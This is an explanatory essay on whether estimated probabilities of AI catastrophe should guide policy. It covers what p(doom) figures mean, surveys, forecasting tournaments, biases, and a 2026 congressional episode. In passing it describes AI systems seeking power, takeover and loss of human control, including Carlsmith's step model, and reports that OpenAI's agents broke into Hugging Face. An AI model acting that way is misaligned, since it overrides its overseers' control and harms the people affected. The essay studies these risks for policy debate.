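# Should estimated probabilities of AI catastrophe guide policy? The case for and against, and the replies from bets, rough estimates and Bayesian updating

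## What a probability of catastrophe means

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, usually by a given date. The notation comes from mathematics, where P(x) stands for the probability of x. AI researchers, company executives and campaigners quote their figures in interviews and on social media, and some present them to governments as a reason to regulate or slow the technology. The phrase was once a dark joke, according to the trade publication eWeek, but by the autumn of 2026 it had become "suddenly mainstream", as the economics columnist Harford (2026) wrote in *The problem with P(doom)*. Critics think the numbers are too poorly supported to guide a government.

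### What a stated figure leaves open

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans, and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". This forecast is unusually clear for its kind because it gives an outcome (everybody dead) and a deadline (roughly September 2036). Harford takes these two requirements, an objective outcome and a date, from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has spent decades measuring how well experts predict.

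Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's sentence correctly but a few lines later changes the date, giving the claim as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030". That is a much stronger claim. If the chance of extinction were the same every year, 10% over the decade would mean about 4% by the end of 2030, while 10% by the end of 2030 would mean about 22% over the decade. If the risk grows as AI systems become more capable, the gap is wider.

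An estimate of ">10%" gives only a lower bound, so the person reporting it might believe the probability is 11% or 80%. A commenter on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected to a similar estimate, of "at least 10%" for the arrival of transformative AI. The commenter said that a lower bound is easier to defend, but that readers never learn the real estimate and anchor on the lowest number in the range.

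Other speakers are vaguer than Hubinger about the outcome itself. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, means "literally everyone on the planet dying", in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (2026). Some people also count the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society, according to Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. With 8.3 billion people alive, that threshold is about 830 million deaths, which would be unprecedented but could still leave nine in ten people alive.

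The term "p(doom)" can refer to several overlapping outcomes, so someone can honestly give different figures without changing their beliefs. A commenter in the discussion *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* says the term conflates AI takeover, human extinction, extinction due to takeover and the loss of all value. Someone who gives takeover a 20% chance, and thinks half of all takeovers would kill everyone, can report a p(doom) of 20% if they mean takeover or 10% if they mean extinction due to takeover.

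A figure may also be conditional, meaning that it applies only if something else happens first. *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024) distinguishes the chance that AI kills us within five to ten years, the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years, and the chance that we die soon after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches people across most intellectual work) or superintelligence (a system that far surpasses them). King adds that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI ever kills us.

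The condition matters because a conditional probability must be multiplied by the chance that the condition comes true before it can serve as a forecast. Suppose one person thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving this century and, if it arrives, a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe. Another is certain that AGI will arrive this century and gives it a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. Both put the overall chance of catastrophe at 10%, but they disagree about how likely AGI is and how dangerous it would be, and therefore about what a government should watch for. If asked for the chance of catastrophe given AGI, they would answer 50% and 10%.

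A probability of catastrophe depends on what people do about the risk, and this is the most awkward condition for policy. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, the researcher Michael Nielsen (2023) calls the whole concept "badly misleading" because humanity can make choices that render doom almost inevitable or extremely unlikely. He reports growing frustrated at hearing people inside AI companies quote their probability fatalistically, as if their own decisions had no part in it. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster puts the risk at 30% if governments pass no new rules and at 5% if they pass strict ones, and expects strict rules with 60% probability. Her overall figure is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 30% = 15%. A minister who reads 15% as the risk of doing nothing has underestimated that risk by half. The relevant number for his decision is the 25-point difference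 between the two conditional estimates, which the overall figure doesn't show.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay by two Princeton computer scientists, thinks forecasters can't leave human efforts out of their estimates of AI risk. Forecasters can ignore human action when estimating the risk from an asteroid, and for climate change they have a fairly clear business-as-usual path. But there is no AI without human action, and companies make their systems controllable partly because customers want controllable products, so nobody expects AI development without safety work. The reader concludes that the probabilistic approach is entirely useless. That goes too far, since one can still estimate the risk with and without a particular law. However, a p(doom) with no stated assumption about policy is close to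 unusable for choosing a policy.

Even a careful person may hold two estimates at once. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*, a forum post, gives the writer's "all-things-considered" estimate in its title. That figure is discounted for the chance that the writer's own reasoning is wrong. The "inside view", which is the estimate before that discount, is 42.22%, about 25 points higher.

It is hard to say how much of the public disagreement comes from people answering different questions. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) suspects that imprecise terminology accounts for some of it. More precise questions would resolve that part, but they would not settle what "10%" means even when the outcome, date and conditions are all specified.

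### Frequencies and degrees of belief

If an urn holds 400 white balls and 600 black ones, the probability of drawing a white ball is 40%. Anyone can check this by repeatedly drawing a ball and putting it back. Out of 100 draws, close to 40 will be white. On this reading, a probability is a long-run frequency, the share of cases in which something happens when the same process runs many times.

*In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the probability of a given draw from an urn with the probability that people will land on Mars before 2050. The urn probability could be exactly 45.11782%, and one could prove it. A person who gave that figure for Mars would sound absurd, and the critic asks why a plain 45% is any better, since the years to 2050 will happen only once. On a strict frequency reading, the Mars figure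 is neither right nor wrong, because it has no meaning.

On the other reading, a probability is a degree of belief, or credence. A person's 45% credence in a Mars landing is how strongly they expect one, given what they know. One traditional way to interpret the number is as a betting price: the person should regard £45 as a fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if the landing happens. Credences must also be consistent with each other. The credences in a landing and in no landing must add up to 100%, and a landing before 2040 can't be more probable than one before 2050. But these rules allow very different credences, since either 5% or 95% for a landing could satisfy all of them.

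P(doom) only makes sense as a credence, since humanity can go extinct at most once. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 and warned of AI's dangers, called a figure of 10% "not unreasonable" in a BBC interview and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". In August 2026, Scribner reports, he told CNN that people who give such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling". These statements are consistent, because Hinton can hold a credence and also think that nothing solid supports it. Reporting a belief is a weaker claim than saying that other people should act on it.

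Some one-off events are easier to assess than others. When Elon Musk says that SpaceX aims to put people on Mars in five to seven years, a sceptic can check whether the company has a working vehicle for the trip, or a lander. Scripps News reports that it has neither. Predictions of extinction offer far fewer such details to check. Alexander agrees that people hold probabilities about AI more lightly than probabilities about Mars, and those more lightly than a weather forecaster's chance of rain, but he thinks a number is still the best way to express a lightly held opinion. Lohn draws the opposite conclusion because he distinguishes randomness, such as not knowing which face of a die will land upwards, from ignorance, such as not knowing what is printed on the faces. He thinks that most of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe is ignorance, and that probability handles ignorance badly.

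### Where the habit of numbers comes from

Most people who think a disaster is fairly likely say so in words, without giving a percentage. The practice of attaching a percentage grew up in two overlapping communities. Rationalists, who gather around the online forum LessWrong, try to reason by the explicit rules of probability. Effective altruists look for the ways of helping others that do the most good for a given amount of money or effort.

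Rationalists give numbers mainly for the sake of candour, because "unlikely" can mean 5% or 25%, and figures let two people see where they differ. King, who shares this outlook, would like people to practise on small things, such as saying "60% I'll go to the party tonight". Effective altruists also need probabilities to compare bed nets with AI safety research. They do this by calculating an expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. By this calculation, a 1% chance of losing all 8.3 billion people alive counts the same as the certain loss of 83 million.

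The same arithmetic created a public-relations problem for the communities. If future generations count, extinction is so bad that even a minuscule probability of it seems to justify any expense. One commenter on King's essay recalls that many outsiders dismissed this argument as "mathematical blackmail". The commenter thinks the biggest change since then was the emphasis on a probability that is not minuscule. Another replies, more critically, that estimates of p(doom) tended to rise after the argument from tiny probabilities had failed, although he allows that progress in AI could also explain the rise.

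King wants people to stop using the term "p(doom)". He thinks that stating a high p(doom) now signals membership in a group, and that AI risk is the worst possible subject for introducing the public to explicit probabilities, because people who hear two strange ideas at once reject both. His objection is about persuasion and doesn't address whether the estimates are any good.

### Starting points and evidence

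When there are enough similar past cases, one can estimate a probability by counting how often the event happened. An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from past accidents among drivers in the same city, then narrows the group by age or type of car. The set of past cases used to estimate the frequency is called the reference class. Much of the argument over AI is about whether extinction has a reference class.

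Credences can also be checked against what happens through calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 17% likely happen about 17% of the time. Calibration partly connects the two readings of probability, because each forecast is a degree of belief about a single event and her record over hundreds of forecasts is a frequency.

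Evidence enters through Bayes' rule. A prior is the credence a person holds before taking a piece of evidence into account, and a posterior is the credence afterwards. The rule is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose someone's prior that people will land on Mars before 2050 is 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. A large uncrewed craft then lands there intact, and she judges this three times as probable if people will land before 2050 as if they won't. Multiplying her odds by three gives 3 to 4, so her posterior is 3/7, or about 43%. A friend who started at 2% (odds of 1 to 49) and accepts the same ratio ends at odds of 3 to 49, or about 6%.

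Both of them have reasoned correctly. Bayes' rule only determines how to move from one credence to the next, so the prior and the likelihood ratio have to come from somewhere else. For AI, Alexander starts from the fact that most technologies have not destroyed the world, which supports a low prior, and then concedes that AI is probably more dangerous than a new way of cracking walnuts. He can't work out how much more dangerous it is by counting past inventions.

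### The question in dispute

Some critics reject p(doom) because, they say, science deals in claims that can be proved or disproved. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, applies this standard in Scripps News. If one-off events could not have probabilities, that would settle the dispute, but it would also rule out all other forecasts of one-off events, including those about Mars.

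Narayanan and Kapoor "largely agree" with Alexander's case for giving probabilities to unique events. They don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, and they accept that such forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. Their objection is empirical and limited to public policy. They argue that the existing estimates of extinction risk from AI are extremely unreliable and lack justification, and that a government that imposes burdens on people owes them reasons it can explain. Better evidence could in principle change their view, though they don't expect it to.

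The question is whether the probability someone assigns to a defined outcome, by a stated date and under stated assumptions about what governments and companies do, is well enough supported for a government to choose between policies based on it, especially costly ones such as restricting AI development. This is a narrower question than the public debate suggests. Someone can answer no while believing that AI may kill everyone, or answer yes while thinking the danger is small, if the evidence gives good support for a small probability.

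Defenders of these estimates have three main replies. The first is that anyone who thinks a stated probability is wrong should be willing to bet money against it. The second is that governments have to act under uncertainty anyway, so even a rough estimate is better than nothing. The third is that, by Bayes' rule, a poor starting estimate does little lasting harm because evidence will correct it.

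## Where the numbers come from and how far apart they are

Estimates of p(doom) come from interviews, social media posts, surveys, forecasting tournaments, and models that multiply the probabilities of several steps. The respondents and the questions vary between sources. Even in a single tournament where everyone answered the same question, some participants put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below one in a billion and others thought it close to certain.

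### Personal statements and step-by-step models

A personal statement takes the least work of any kind of estimate and usually comes with the least explanation. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two from inside the industry. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the chance of human extinction at about 50% and gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. People who think the danger is negligible often decline to give a number, so a list of quoted percentages will lean towards the views of people who are worried. Yann LeCun, one of the best-known sceptics among AI researchers, has said only that AI is less likely to wipe out humanity than an asteroid is.

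Some forecasters show their working by breaking the question into steps. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did so in his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, which looks ahead to 2070. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results of a large forecasting tournament with its organisers, lists his first four steps:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that plan and act strategically (65%).
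- There are strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
- Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but look attractive anyway (40%).
- Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause enormous damage, say over $1 trillion (65%).

Each percentage assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying them gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65, or about 14%. The remaining steps, from enormous damage to permanent catastrophe, bring Carlsmith's total down to 5%.

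This method lets a critic identify which step looks wrong, but small errors compound. If all four percentages were ten points higher, the 14% would become 25%, and if they were ten points lower, it would become 6%.

The steps may also be less independent than they look. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal recalls that in 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had imagined six stages and given Trump a 50% chance of surviving each. Trump won, and Silver later acknowledged the mistake. A candidate who survives three stages has shown that he is stronger than the forecaster assumed, so his chance at the fourth should be higher than 50%. The same could be true of AI. If companies deploy one dangerous system despite the warnings, they are probably the kind that would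 deploy another.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys can reach people who would never volunteer a number. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the latest survey, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The group emailed researchers at 19,874 addresses who had published in six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after the group removed those it had invited by mistake.

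The best-known question is about the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the 2023 round. The median doubled while the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a fairly small change of opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

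This survey probably comes closest to the opinion of the research field, but its question sets no deadline and counts disempowerment along with death. Portfolio adds that the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less in those venues.

Other expert panels have used much lower thresholds for catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 272 experts who rated 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. Its definition of "catastrophic" included anything that killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, so a purely financial disaster would qualify. Assuming business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. With pragmatic safeguards, that number fell to five. Both figures are counts of risks, so neither is a p(doom), although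 the first could easily be misreported as one.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Narayanan and Kapoor call the most elaborate and well-executed exercise of its kind. Its 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers, and superforecasters, who have outstanding measured records of forecasting short-run, mostly geopolitical events. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its results are now historical.

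Participants began with their own forecasts, then revised them over four stages in teams where experts and superforecasters argued. They had to write down their reasons, and the organisers gave prizes for good ones. The institute could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so it rewarded participants on long-run questions for predicting the other participants' answers.

The institute defined AI extinction as any outcome in which AI left fewer than 5,000 people alive. The median AI expert gave this a 3% chance by 2100, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. Three-quarters of superforecasters gave it 1% or less, and the lowest quarter's answers were too small to distinguish from zero on the institute's chart.

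The two groups disagreed even more about earlier dates. The median expert's estimate of the risk by 2100 was about eight times the median superforecaster's. For the risk by 2050 it was 37 times as high (1.1% against 0.03%), and for the risk by 2030 it was 200 times as high (0.02% against 0.0001%).

Medians hide most of the disagreement. When titotal plotted the raw answers for 2100, the highest superforecaster estimate was 100 billion times the lowest, even without the people who answered exactly zero. For extinction by 2030, the AI experts ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. These extremes exaggerate the practical disagreement, because a government would treat one in a billion and one in a trillion alike. The range from 0.25% to 12% among the middle half of the experts is more troubling, because the two ends differ by a factor of 48 and could justify very different policies.

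The superforecasters and AI experts disagreed mostly about what happens once AGI exists, rather than when it will arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. The comparison is rough because only 23 AI experts answered the conditional question and the survey didn't define extinction.

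Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in months of discussion. To find out why, the Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people from opposite camps, whose estimates were 20% and 0.12%.

Both groups still gave AI the largest share when the institute asked them to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts against different existential risks. Someone can think a catastrophe is unlikely and want more money spent on preventing it, if they believe very little is being spent now.

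### Percentages and odds

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimate for human extinction from any cause by 2100 was 5%, close to the tournament experts' 6%. Their median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 2%.

In a follow-up survey, the institute gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median estimate for extinction from any cause fell from 5%, or 1 in 20, to 1 in 15 million, which is a factor of 750,000. The median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

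The lower figure isn't necessarily the better one. It implies that human extinction this century is 50 times less likely than the lightning death in the example, yet the tournament's superforecasters put extinction from natural causes alone, such as asteroids and volcanoes, at about 1 in 23,000. The experiment shows that most respondents had no stable number in mind. They felt that extinction was unlikely and gave whatever counted as a small number on the scale in front of them.

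The Forecasting Research Institute changed the format and supplied the examples at the same time, so the experiment can't separate their effects. In the comments on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one reader suggested testing percentages with examples of rare events, and odds with examples of common ones. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, thought the format had affected tournament participants less, since most of the experts had already formed careful views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic agreed but said the effect could be a thousand times weaker and still change the estimates a great deal.

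Some evidence suggests that experts are sensitive to wording too. In AI Impacts' latest survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the 56-year difference is hard to explain except by how people read the questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports a gap of more than 69 years in the 2023 round.

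### Surveying the worried

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in AI safety and related fields, surveyed the people due to attend. They asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and the range was 5% to 95%.

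The question doesn't mention AI, so it also covers nuclear war and pandemics. Respondents read "disempowerment" in different ways, which must explain some of the spread between 5% and 95%. One put extinction below 10% and thought that a disempowered humanity might still have a good future. Another counted an outcome as disempowerment only if few or no human values survived.

The table sets this survey beside the others.

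| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 0.38% |
| 29 AI experts, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 3% |
| College graduates, answering in percentages | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 2% |
| College graduates, answering "1 in X" | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 1 in 30 million |
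| Published AI researchers, December 2024 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 10% |
| 59 summit attendees, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | 25% |

The table doesn't show a trend from 0.38% in 2022 to 25% in 2026, because the later surveys covered a broader outcome and sampled different people. Opinion may well have shifted as AI improved, but only repeated surveys like AI Impacts' can measure how much.

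### Reasons to suspect the estimates are too high

The clearest evidence is for self-selection. Before a public event at Harvard on existential risk from AI, the organisers asked the audience a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' question. The median answer fell between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. People who choose to attend such an event are obviously not a random sample. The summit attendees are an even clearer case, since many have built their careers around the risk.

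The tournament had a milder version of the problem. About 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter suggested that an expert who spends months debating the end of the world with strangers is probably unusually open to strange ideas. This conjecture could be tested by recruiting academics from unrelated fields.

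People who study a danger closely may worry more because they understand it better, or because worriers tend to choose the field. The surveys can't show which explanation is right, and selection alone doesn't prove that the people selected are wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor think selection also affects AI researchers in general, since many enter the field because they believe AI will change the world. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also objects to the way AI Impacts framed its question. AI Impacts found in 2023 that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which suggests that the mix of respondents was reasonable but doesn't show whether worried researchers were more likely to reply.

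Group identity is harder to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor, like King, think a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause, but neither essay offers data. In the tournament, participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. This is a hint that something besides knowledge of AI influenced their AI estimates. A general pessimism, or a habit of choosing larger numbers, would explain the pattern.

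Anchoring, the tendency to estimate close to a number one has recently seen, may explain much of the "1 in X" result. It can also spread an estimate from one person to the next. titotal imagines a prominent researcher who gives 5% for some new danger. Others start from 5% when they make their own estimates, and 5% soon becomes the moderate position. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that the tournament's published medians will anchor future forecasters in the same way.

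Trying to avoid overconfidence can also inflate estimates. In titotal's example, a friend who knows nothing about volcanoes has to estimate the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years. He thinks going below 5% would be overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 0.007%, roughly 700 times lower.

### Reasons to suspect they are too low

Normalcy bias, the tendency to expect the future to resemble the present, has the opposite effect. The tournament provides evidence about this bias because some of its short-run questions now have answers. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters assigned an average probability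 of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and experts assigned 24.6%.

Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they underestimated AI progress in particular, not change in general. That mistake doesn't show that AI will kill anyone, but it matters for the superforecasters' 0.38%, because their estimates more than quadrupled when they assumed AGI by 2070. Someone who shares their reasoning but expects faster progress should give a higher estimate.

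Professional caution may also hold estimates down. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that executives choose words that "sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private. This is weaker evidence than the forecasting record. It is one former employee's account of how people speak in public, and a researcher filling in a survey has less to lose by being candid.

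Nobody knows whether these pressures, which could all affect the same survey, make estimates too high or too low overall. Most of the evidence that estimates are too high concerns who answers and how the question is asked, while the best evidence that they are too low concerns how fast AI improves.

### What averaging can and can't fix

Averaging scattered estimates works well when people make independent errors. Suppose 100 people measure a wall and each is typically off by 10 cm, some too high and some too low. Most of these errors cancel, and the average is typically off by only 1 cm, which is the individual error divided by the square root of the number of people.

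Now suppose that all the tape measures came from the same faulty batch and read 3 cm too long. The average will be about 3 cm too high however many people take part. If *s* is the size of the shared error, *p* the typical personal error and *n* the number of people, the typical error of the average is

√(*s*² + *p*²/*n*)

With these numbers, it is 10.4 cm for one person, 3.2 cm for 100 people and 3.0 cm for 10,000. Adding more people after the first hundred barely reduces it.

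Both kinds of error appear in the tournament. On the 38 questions settled by 2025, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, so many personal errors did cancel. But most people underestimated AI progress, so the median was too low as well. That shared error became clear only because there were benchmark results to compare with the forecasts. An estimate of extinction by 2100 can't be corrected this way in time to be useful.

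The reported figure also depends on how the answers are averaged. If five people answer 0.001%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%, their median is 1%, but their mean is about 12%, almost all of it due to the two highest answers. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the answers, is about 0.5%. The median is the middle person's answer, while the mean is the natural choice for someone who thinks each of the five is equally likely to be right. A politician who hears that "experts say 12%" won't know that the median of the same answers is 1%.

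Large samples can also give a false impression of precision. The upper end of the tournament's 95% confidence interval for the median superforecaster's estimate of total extinction risk by 2100 was only about twice the lower end. That interval shows how precisely the institute had measured the median, but it doesn't account for the chance that superforecasters share a mistake.

An extreme case is *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' question. The models' 10% estimate matches the researchers' latest median. But language models learn from overlapping collections of text that include many published estimates of p(doom), so the 241 answers may add little information to those estimates.

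## How the numbers are put to lawmakers

Most estimates of p(doom) circulate among researchers and forecasters. In September 2026 one of them reached Congress and the president within two days.

### From a resignation to the White House

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after four months there. He had spent three years, mostly at OpenAI, working on the first and largest stage of training language models. In a thread on X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote, without giving a probability, that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...".

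The number came from Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic. He replied that Coxon was right and added his own estimate of more than 10% within the next decade. According to International Business Times Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*, he also stressed that current models pose a relatively low risk and that his concern was future systems able to improve themselves, but this context was less widely repeated. Others soon attached Hubinger's number to Coxon's deadline. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* applies the 10% to "this decade", the same mistake Shendruk made, although the article itself correctly gives the longer period.

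People in the field had quoted similar or higher figures for years, but to a smaller audience. By 11 September Coxon's post had more than 150 million views, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s going to be fine’* (2026). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) traced the panic to millions of people discovering that AI researchers routinely put odds on human extinction.

On 9 September Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, discussed the thread on the television show *The View*. Cruz oversees the Senate committee responsible for the Commerce Department, where the government's own AI safety researchers work, so his opinion matters more than most. He said the thread reminded him of interviewing Elon Musk on his podcast the year before. He asked Musk for the odds that AI destroys humanity, Musk answered "10-20%", and Cruz thought, "holy crap". Cruz's account included no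 deadline for the figure, no assumption about policy and no explanation of how Musk arrived at it.

Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for action that week. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Representative Ted Lieu called Coxon's post "exhibit number 739" for passing his AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down.

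Lieu's joke is accurate about the order of events. He had introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would place independent government auditors inside AI companies, grew out of a draft from June. Work on both proposals therefore began before Hubinger posted his estimate, and the break-in had prompted Lieu's.

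On 10 September, reporters asked President Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. He answered, "No, I don't have any" (Mason, 2026, *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*). His worry was losing to China. He told another reporter that "we'll always have something to stop them". A few days later he called the fears a "hoax" and argued that the only guardrails needed were a smart president and the country itself (Geo News, 2026, *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'*). He did not offer a lower estimate in any of these remarks or explain what was wrong with Hubinger's.

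The Washington Post's editorial board, quoted in The Week's *Will AI end humanity?*, argued that people who build AI have no "special knowledge of what machines that do not yet exist will someday become" and can't predict how society will adapt. The Week points out that the Post's owner, Jeff Bezos, co-founded an AI company. Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technology at the research organisation RAND, is quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). He thinks people mistake predictions of AI extinction for quantitative forecasts when they are "better understood as prophecies", because they all depend on untestable assumptions about how events would lead to extinction. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, considers extinction by AI a story that the industry has imposed on everybody else.

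Some of these writers wanted new rules for the industry even though they rejected the forecast. The Post feared that Congress would overregulate, but Thomas Claburn of The Register, who found Coxon and Hubinger "unpersuasive", wanted laws that would jail executives whose models do harm. *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026), an October editorial in The Korea Times, urged Congress to make companies disclose dangerous capabilities and safety incidents in confidence, and to clarify who is liable when outsiders are hurt. Many worried researchers would share these demands.

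### The autumn

The House had four working days left before a six-week recess and the midterm elections. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own AI bill, Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). A day later, Everett and Gold judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) that Congress had almost no chance left to act before the election. At the end of the month, the White House obtained a voluntary agreement from AI companies on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight.

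Lawmakers asked for a probability most directly in New York, where on 5 October the City Council questioned AI companies and former employees about a set of local bills. Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that the Speaker, Julie Menin, asked the companies to "quantify the risk imposed by AI in the worst-case catastrophic scenario". Morgan Dwyer, who runs policy development at OpenAI, replied, "I don't know", and added that it didn't matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable".

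The former employees were more willing to commit themselves. Coxon testified that humanity was "more likely than not" to lose control of AI on the current path and that this "could" end in extinction. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, puts the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three", as Gioino reported in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (2026). Both estimates are of the chance of losing control, so neither can be compared directly with Hubinger's estimate of the chance that everybody dies.

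Dwyer's answer sounds stricter than any percentage, but a company that refuses to run even a 1% risk needs some way of telling whether it is running one. Instead of a percentage, Dwyer proposed that companies shouldn't train a model unless they can make "an extremely strong case" that people can keep it under control, as quoted in The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks*. This standard is useful because it shifts the burden of proof from the people predicting disaster to the people building the system, but it leaves open who decides whether the case is strong enough.

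Democrats won majorities in both houses in the November elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In one exit poll, cited by the law firm Crowell & Moring in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The poll doesn't distinguish fear of extinction from anger about data centres, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres.

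At the start of December, neither of the two House bills had become law. The Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November. Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, possibly without her Republican co-author, to add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Members of both parties had formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation. Twelve weeks after Hubinger's post, the number had contributed to a great deal of attention, but it had not led to a federal statute.

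### One number, opposite meanings

In 2023 the hosts of the podcast *Hard Fork* asked Lina Khan for her p(doom). Khan was then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency for competition and consumer protection. She said she had to stay an optimist and put the probability at about 15%.

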